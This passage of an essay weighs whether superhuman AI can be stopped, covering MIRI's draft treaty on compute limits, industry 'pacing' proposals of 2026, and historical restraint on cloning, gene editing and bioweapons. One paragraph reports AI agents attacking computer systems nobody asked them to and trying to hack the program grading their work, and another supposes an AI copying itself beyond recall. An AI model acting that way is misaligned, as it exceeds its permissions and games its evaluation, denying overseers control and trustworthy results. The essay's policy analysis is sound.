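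Better information can also make a race more dangerous near the end. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification calms a race while both sides are far from the goal, but a country that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid total defeat. The paper recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. If the winner had to give the loser 2 of its 10 points, the confidence A needs at a 10 per cent risk would fall from 75 per cent to 25 per cent. But the winner would have to keep this promise when it alone had a superhuman machine and perhaps nobody could force it to.

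Real races also have more than two competitors. If A has five rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 59 per cent. A may therefore have good reason to race even if each rival is fairly trustworthy.

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Governments could police AI more easily than most software, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China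 has begun to develop its own supply chain, but secretly duplicating the whole industry would be very hard.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100, an Nvidia chip that the researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings, the waste heat and the power lines.

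Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their paper includes a full draft of a treaty based on these bottlenecks. The United States and China would lead a coalition and take its main decisions by consensus. Their inspectors would enforce limits on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model. Several leading models of 2025 were a little over this limit.
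- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

Owners would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few private individuals. Companies could keep running existing models but could not improve them much. The treaty would also forbid research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that in an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change key thresholds for up to thirty days.

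If a member suspected a secret project, it could request an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Informers could get asylum. If a country persisted, whether or not it belonged to the coalition, members could impose sanctions, then turn to sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large groups of chips or make them unusable. These threats raise each side's trust in the other and also make it less likely that a country racing alone would win the 10 points.

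The researchers estimate how quickly the coalition could register hidden groups of chips and how quickly the owners could reach the limit of 10^24 operations.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach the limit | Registered after |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 100 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

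The figures in the two columns are uncomfortably close. This wouldn't matter much at first, since by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and none was superhuman. But if better algorithms keep tripling what the same chips can do every year, a model that needs 10^24 operations today will need only 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it in about a week on 16 chips, which inspectors would not have to monitor.

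This is why the treaty has to restrict research as well as hardware. If the restrictions slowed the improvement in algorithms to 10 per cent a year, the same hundredfold fall would take 48 years. But progress can also come suddenly, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' ordinary progress. A MIRI analysis published in December 2025 suggests that developers who are catching up with the leaders may find such savings much faster than many people had expected.

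Cheaper and more efficient chips would have a similar effect, since a smaller data centre is easier to hide. Some chips are already hidden. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. It is also impossible to withdraw a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The treaty tries to stop people from substantially improving such models by setting a stricter limit of 10^23 operations on further training, but people who had downloaded them could keep using them.

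The draft treaty has no end date. Its designers say the halt might have to last for decades, but they don't firmly forecast how long it would hold, and admit that success is hard to predict. They do estimate how much time weaker measures would gain. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Vinge was therefore right about countries that stop alone, at least for AI, and even two together would gain little time unless they could stop the rest.

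The treaty could also restrict more than one route. It would allow later limits on brain-inspired AI and on connectomics, the brain mapping that emulation depends on, if that research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. It would still allow genetic enhancement.

### From "untenable" to fourteen days

Calls for restraint grew during the year after the draft appeared. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

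The heads of the companies were not yet asking for anything similar. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the arrival of very powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" and called the idea of stopping it "fundamentally untenable". He supported limited rules but thought stronger evidence of danger might eventually justify much more.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that companies were close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without ending it. The signatories did not promise to slow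 down. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

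His first reason is also a problem for MIRI's treaty. In 2025 its designers thought that existing models were probably not good enough at AI research to advance it much just by running. They warned that once models were good enough, a ban would have to restrict how people used them as well as how they trained new ones, and that compliance would be much harder to check. If Amodei is right, models have reached that point or are close to it.

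Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. He stressed that he meant pacing development, not halting it. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well.

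Several rivals backed him within days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, among those who agreed that development needed to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the idea more cautiously. Musk had earlier indicated that he was in the race only because he believed the race would happen without him. That is a good reason to race in a trust dilemma, but it disappears if the others really stop.

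Amodei also argued that if both sides slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," they would give up relatively little strategic advantage, just as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles without removing either side's deterrent. The formula for relative security implies the same if both sides slow down equally. But it is less clear how inspectors would measure the speed of research than how they would count missiles.

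The White House was not persuaded. Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that on 13 September President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed the warnings on unspecified "negative forces". PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake America.

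Beijing also objected to the proposal, denouncing the essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook", according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Goertzel, who has long worked on human-level AI, thought many of Amodei's worries reasonable but mixed with self-interest. Anthropic had money at stake, as it was preparing for a possibly record-breaking stock market flotation. OpenAI said it would postpone its own. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and judged major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

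American competition law may be another obstacle. It exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less, so companies that want to agree to stop racing may need the government's permission. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But Amodei had said in his essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

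At the end of November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended steps similar to Anthropic's for the whole industry. Amodei proposed legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own after training each model that advanced the frontier. But he still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

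The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sharply criticised the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, so the promise would delay a possible catastrophe by less than three months, even if nobody made any progress during the waits. He compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver ought to stop rather than slow down a little. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever their competitors do.

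The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, was more polite but wanted much more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's estimates of what each wait would achieve if developers applied it throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
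|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but go as slowly as he could without losing the race.

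Häggström thinks a company or country has a duty to stop even if its rivals refuse to. In the second payoff table, a company whose rival races loses three points by stopping, and reduces the chance of disaster only from 15 per cent to 10. A company that cared about everyone's loss, and not just its own, might still think stopping worthwhile. Lifland's plan would instead use a pause to raise the rival's trust and find out whether it would reciprocate. But the rival could use the time to catch up.

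The approval of Altman, Musk and Hassabis shows that fierce rivals can endorse restraint in public, but it is weak evidence that they will practise it. In both payoff tables each side gains if the other holds back, so even a company that intended to race would have reason to praise a slowdown. The embedded evaluators are better evidence, because the companies give up some secrecy by accepting them, and the evaluators could help each company check on the others. Anthropic also gives up something by waiting 14 days, though not much. The longer waits remain a proposal, and Anthropic has not offered to adopt them alone. One would expect roughly this behaviour from a company that feared AI but did not trust its competitors.

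These events do not yet prove Vinge right. He claimed that progress would continue even if every government in the world was in deadly fear of the result. In 2026 the American president thought the warnings were exaggerated, so nobody yet knows what frightened governments would do. But he rejected a slowdown for the same reason Vinge gave, and a president who thinks the danger is too small to justify restraint will see no point in an agreement, even with a rival he trusts.

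Even if companies and governments had adopted every waiting period that Amodei suggested, superhuman AI might have arrived only a few months later. Stronger proposals would delay it for much longer without ruling it out. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that scientists and the public could eventually lift, and the last stage of MIRI's plan is to build superintelligence safely. If a halt lasted twenty years, with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of some other event that prevented superhuman intelligence for good, it would reduce the chance of superhuman intelligence ever arriving by about 2 per cent. The halt could matter enormously to the people alive during those years, and to whether the machines were safe when they came, but it would barely change a forecast that they would come eventually.

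## Has humanity ever left a powerful technology unbuilt?

Vinge argued that rivalry makes it impossible to stop a technology like superhuman AI. Another argument for this conclusion is that inventors have often reached the same idea independently at about the same time, which suggests that the idea would have come without any one of them. But people have also left some powerful technologies alone for decades.

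### Inventions with several inventors

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone. Brian Potter, in an essay reposted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), says Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Gray, while Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, says Gray arrived three hours before Bell. The order matters little, because at least three other people had already made working telephones. Kelly doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything, but he makes one of the fullest cases that technology in general is inevitable.

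The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such inventions and discoveries in 1922. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on a single inventor. At least six men, for example, claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" they asked.

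Robert Merton, another sociologist, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the problem. In 1961, he had proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have had only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For instance, Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other people later rediscovered them. Most potential multiples leave no such record, because researchers tend to drop a project when they hear that somebody else has finished it.

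Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear physicists apart. Six teams, three American and the others French, German and Soviet, each worked out the formula for the critical mass that a chain reaction needs. If one team had missed it, the other five would still have found it. But four of the teams treated the formula as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. Nearly everyone who looked for the formula found it, but building the weapon also took an enormous industrial effort that a government had to order.

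Kelly thinks the electric bulb was inevitable, but not any particular version of it. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs differed in shape, filament and wiring. Someone could similarly hold that a superhuman mind is bound to come, whatever its design.

### How much of this is chance?

The psychologist Dean Simonton tested whether chance could produce lists like these. Imagine 1,000 possible discoveries that scientists make at random and independently of each other. If each has λ successful discoverers on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a discovery has exactly k of them:

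P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

The table shows the expected results for two values of λ.

| Number of discoverers | Discoveries if λ is 1 | Discoveries if λ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 50 |
| One | 368 | 149 |
| Two | 184 | 224 |
| Three or more | 80 | 577 |

With λ at 1, scientists make 264 of the discoveries more than once. A historian who listed all 264 might conclude that discoveries are inevitable, even though scientists missed 368 others. Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely. When he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the times as explanations for 579 multiples, chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the times.

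Social conditions still matter when discovery depends on chance, because λ depends on how much people already know and how many of them are searching. λ also grows with time, so if the search continues at the same rate for three times as long, λ rises from 1 to 3 and the number of missed discoveries falls from 368 to 50. Simonton's result is therefore evidence against the claim that a discovery must come when conditions are right for it, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it will come eventually.

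Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reject the Poisson model but still accept Merton's conclusion. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced the earlier work they drew on most, and counted papers as multiples if they displaced the same predecessor. A few predecessors had far more successors than a Poisson distribution would allow, and the lists of Merton and Simonton showed the same pattern. These results support inevitability less strongly than they suggest, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and if a few problems attract most of the discoverers, fewer people are left to solve the others if one researcher doesn't.

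A list of discoveries made independently more than once doesn't show how common they are, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* Structural biologists, however, register nearly every protein they map, and only 2.9 per cent of these proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If someone gives up on an idea and there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent.

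But people search much harder for things they expect to be important. The most popular group of proteins attracted nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the search for ideas whose importance people can see in advance. Superhuman intelligence is surely one of those, so the failure of any one laboratory would probably make little difference if the goal is within reach.

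The lists can't show that superhuman intelligence is within reach. Ogburn and Thomas could ask about the electric railway because railways and electric motors already existed, but nobody knows all the parts a superhuman mind would need. The lists also contain only things that somebody made, so they can't show how many feasible inventions people never attempted. The history of the electric railway is good evidence that one inventor can replace another. But few people, if any, were trying to stop it, so its history doesn't show what happens when governments and scientists decide that nobody should build something.

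### Technologies that people resisted

The research group AI Impacts has looked for evidence of that kind. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. The results are in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023), which covers three investigated cases:

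- Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have obstructed even the experiments.
- Nuclear power would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, to countries that turned against it.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, could have saved 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic. Ethics boards held them back, probably because a board gets the blame if a volunteer dies but not if a vaccine comes late.

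Even the low ends of these ranges show that a large benefit does not guarantee that people will pursue a technology. But the cases are weaker evidence about whether a technology will ever exist. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and now imports electricity from France, which kept its reactors. The list is also as selective as Ogburn and Thomas's. AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so its list cannot show how often restraint succeeds.

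AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases of restraint, but has not investigated them. Restraint in those two areas, and in human cloning and mirror life, is closer to a ban on superhuman intelligence, because most people who object to these technologies want nobody anywhere to pursue them.

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned human reproductive cloning, and the United States has no federal ban but several state ones. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned girl in 2002 but never produced any evidence. The technique has improved, and in 2018 Chinese scientists cloned two macaques after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A human attempt with that success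 rate would mean many failed pregnancies, which is one reason doctors refuse to try. Cloning would offer some infertile people a genetically related child, but they can usually turn to IVF or donors instead.

**Heritable gene editing.** In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Doctors already had safer ways to stop the virus from passing from father to child, and scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Most countries with a policy on heritable editing forbid it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials.

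Pressure on this ban is growing. Since 2025, several American companies have openly pursued heritable editing, including Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive has raised about $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI. It says it will not go ahead unless research shows that editing is safe. By the end of 2025, none of the three had announced a pregnancy, and professional societies for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. The companies say they mostly aim to prevent inherited disease, which parents can often avoid by choosing among unedited embryos. Editing embryos to raise intelligence would be far harder than editing them to prevent such diseases.

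**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of germs that might spread unpredictably. In 1972, governments began signing a convention that forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

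**Mirror life.** Most amino acids can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from the same one. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. The 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, thought such a cell was at least ten years away. Mirror molecules could be used to make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce many of these molecules without a mirror cell.

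| | What people gave up | Who enforces restraint | How long by the end of 2026 | Did anyone defect? | Motive compared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Genetically related children for a few people | National laws, doctors | 29 years since Dolly | Claims, but no confirmed case | Much weaker |
| Heritable gene editing | Prevention of some diseases, perhaps enhancement | National laws, regulators, scientific opinion | About 11 years since the first edits to human embryos | Yes, He in 2018 | Weaker, but growing |
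| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing | A treaty without inspectors | 54 years since the treaty opened | Yes, the Soviet Union for about two decades | Strong for armies, but they had substitutes |
| Mirror life | Easier production of some drugs, scientific knowledge | Scientists and funders | 2 years | None known | Much weaker |

### How good is the comparison with AI?

The motives in these cases were mostly much weaker than the motives for building superhuman AI. A country that refuses to clone people does not fall behind its neighbours, and a couple who want a child rarely need a clone. A company working towards superhuman AI can also sell each model it builds along the way, whereas a partly built mirror bacterium is worth little. Someone commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar point about nuclear power, whose benefits are harder to realise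 than AI's. A developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so it will be harder to find political support for strict rules on AI.

People can profit from a technology without going on to develop a closely related one that is forbidden. Breeders clone horses and cattle for money, and pet owners pay for copies of their dogs, but nobody is known to have produced a human clone. It probably helps that cloning an animal is so easy to distinguish from cloning a human. There is no equally obvious boundary between AI models that would be permitted and those that would be forbidden.

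In other respects AI should be easier to restrain. The chips and data centres behind the leading AI models are much easier to police than He Jiankui's work, which needed only a small team and the help of a fertility clinic, or the Soviet programme, which could hide among ordinary drug factories. AI Impacts looks for people who gave something up to protect others, but the builders of a superhuman AI that escaped control might be among its victims. Restraint could therefore be in their own interest, provided they believed in the danger.

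Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. At least one government had a strong motive to build them, and it ran a large secret programme despite promising not to. Yet the convention banning them outlasted that programme, and other countries did not openly abandon the convention in response. Restrictions on gene editing also survived the birth of edited children in China, and may have become stronger, since the Chinese government responded with a criminal law.

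Whether a ban on superhuman intelligence could survive a breach depends on what the violators built. If inspectors found a superhuman system in a sealed data centre and could switch it off and destroy every copy, the ban could continue, as the ban on heritable gene editing did after He's experiment. If the system had already copied itself across the world, or no one could make it stop, the ban would have nothing left to prevent. Mirror life is the closest parallel, because a mirror bacterium that escaped and multiplied could not be recalled. Society could not decently undo the existence of a genetically enhanced person, but one such person would not necessarily lead to another.

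A ban can mostly work even if someone breaks it once, but building superhuman intelligence once would be enough to fulfil the prediction that it will exist, even if inspectors destroyed the machine the next day. Heritable gene editing happened in 2018, although nearly every scientist and government had held back.

The length of these restraints is also much less reassuring than it looks. If the chance of a cloned baby were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 75 per cent chance (0.99^29) of seeing none in 29 years. Even at 9 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 6 per cent. The record therefore can't rule out a yearly risk of several per cent, which is far too high for a ban that has to last for ever. It is also consistent with a risk so low that nobody ever clones a baby. Twenty-nine years are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and two years of restraint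 over mirror life are almost no evidence either way.

### Grace's argument

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that others worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, though she does not say that slowing it is certainly wise. She also argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

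Progress can also be slow when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Penicillin did arrive, so the example is better evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it can stay unbuilt.

Grace also thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Without any treaty, hardly anyone eats sand, because it would do them no good, or wears Victorian dress, because others would find it odd. Many countries have similarly held back from genetically altering humans, with no explicit agreement, even though doing so might make them more competitive. If developers came to believe that a superhuman AI would probably kill them, not building it would be in their own interest,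 like not eating sand.

Grace also questions whether it makes sense to race against a rival who is already racing. In one of her models, a misaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends everything on speed. The best response can still be to spend everything on safety, because half of the benefit of that safety work carries over to the rival's machine. In the earlier payoff tables, a country could do nothing to make its rival's AI safer. Grace's models show that "they will build it anyway" is not always a reason to build it faster, though she says the models are probably not very good and that the right choice depends on many uncertain numbers.

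A sceptic can accept all of this and still answer that slowing a technology is different from preventing it. Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, argues that better algorithms let weaker and weaker groups build dangerous AI, which is the problem that led MIRI to include research in its draft treaty. He suggests that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if every powerful developer held back, somebody else would still succeed later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

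Grace largely accepts this as a forecast. "You probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever," she writes, meaning AI with general abilities at about the human level, and she grants that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. She thinks such a delay could still be very valuable, because each extra year gives researchers more time to work on safety, and politics and public opinion might change in the meantime. She also suspects the delay could be much longer, because regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for more than a year or two.

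Yudkowsky's point about falling costs does not settle how long restraint can last. Gene editing has become cheap and many clinics can handle human embryos, yet more than seven years after He Jiankui's announcement there were still no more than five known edited children. Cheap tools defeat restraint only if someone with access to them wants the result enough to defy everyone else. Few people want a cloned or edited child that badly, but many more want the money and power that a superhuman AI might bring. If building one ever became as cheap as running a fertility clinic, the record of cloning would give little reason to expect restraint.

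## What follows from believing that it is inevitable?

People are less likely to hold back from building something if they expect others to build it anyway. In a May 2015 email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit. By the end of the year, the two men had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit.

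Altman treats a forecast as a reason to act. *Against racing to AGI* lists the expectation of a rival as one of the assumptions the case for racing depends on, because there is no urgency without a rival.

### How the belief could make itself true

Suppose the directors of ten laboratories differ in how readily they would join a race. The first will build superhuman AI whatever the others do. The second will build it if at least one other laboratory does, the third if at least two do, and so on up to the tenth, who will build it only if all nine others do. The first director starts, so the second joins, and before long all ten are building. But if the second director instead waits for two others, the first starts and nobody follows.

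If somebody then persuades all ten directors that the race is inevitable and that everybody will join it, each will expect nine rivals. That is enough to make even the most reluctant director build, so all ten build and the forecast comes true. The forecast causes the race in this altered group, whereas all ten directors in the original group would have raced without it.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who thought discoveries became virtually inevitable, also popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, a false belief that prompts new behaviour "which makes the originally false conception come true". Prophecies can also be self-defeating, preventing what they predict. A warning about superhuman AI could be either kind, since it might frighten governments into banning the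 technology or make them want to get it first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that such warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

The chip industry shows that a shared belief in progress can help bring it about. Gordon Moore called his own law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that companies would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the industry's American trade association used the law as the baseline for its technology plans. But the smaller transistors also had to be physically possible, and companies had to keep adding researchers to develop them.

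Belief in human-level AI can attract funding for an attempt to build it, but doesn't ensure that the attempt succeeds. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a repeating cycle in which apparent breakthroughs led researchers to predict "true AI", governments and companies invested heavily, and the funding disappeared when progress stalled.

### What divides believers from sceptics

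Fisher and Severini examine where the belief comes from. They call people who expect AI to transform society transformationalists. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, are certain of it, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it likely. They also divide sceptics into weak and strong. Weak sceptics, such as Theodore Modis, are willing to forecast the distant future but expect a different curve. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

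Fisher and Severini think these people disagree mainly about history and philosophy, and much less about how AI works. One question is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it if it did. Another is how much of the past is relevant. Kurzweil's curve begins with the Big Bang, and most historians would hesitate to generalise over so long a period. The last question is whether innovations will multiply faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. If they do, the result is a Singularity. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates, and if both multiply at the same rate, progress continues steadily.

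The sceptics' curves can mislead as well. Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population. About 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet.

Fisher and Severini also find that weak transformationalists depend on strong ones more than they seem to. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. People who already took the Singularity seriously were probably overrepresented, so the results may partly reflect that existing belief rather than independent support for it.

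They go too far in saying that their three questions cannot be answered by scientific proof. Nobody can prove an answer now, but there is still relevant evidence. Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in several industries, and a machine that solves famous open problems is at least relevant to whether intelligence needs biology.

They conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They infer this from the advantage of being first and do not measure it. The conclusion is plausible for AI, but much less so for slow routes such as genetic enhancement, which competition does little to drive.

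### Who gains from the claim?

Critics suspect that the belief spreads because it is profitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan described a "manufacture of inevitability" in which investors put in money because human-level AI seems near, researchers go where they think the future is, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research are then left short of money and people, and the future "narrows to match the prediction". He is particularly suspicious of the claim that human-level AI is five to twenty years away, because that is soon enough to justify enormous investment but too distant for anyone to be held accountable yet.

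AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes a "veneer of inevitability", the idea that if one company doesn't achieve human-level AI, another will. This applies to companies the same reasoning that others apply to routes. The institute says the idea gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* finds that the essays Altman and Amodei published in 2024 treat such AI as inevitable and present their companies as indispensable to its going well. Because rivals have good reason to sound different, the paper attributes the similarity to the position both companies occupy. It accepts that talk of inevitability may help keep the companies' valuations high, but argues that this talk also creates the authority the two men claim. However, two essays are a small sample, and the paper does not study whether readers believed them.

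People who warn about AI's dangers have also been accused of self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, an AI investor, who claimed that company heads who issue such warnings want regulations that would shut out new competitors.

Company heads can profit from calling superhuman AI inevitable and still be right. Suppose they would call it inevitable in 95 per cent of the cases where it is and in 90 per cent of the cases where it isn't. Hearing them say so should then raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 51. Their financial interest makes their statements very weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. Vinge also made the claim decades before anyone could raise billions on it. His only commercial interest was in selling novels, and he complained that the claim made them harder to write. O'Sullivan himself says that his political argument does not depend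 on whether superintelligence arrives.

### Telling a prediction from a prophecy

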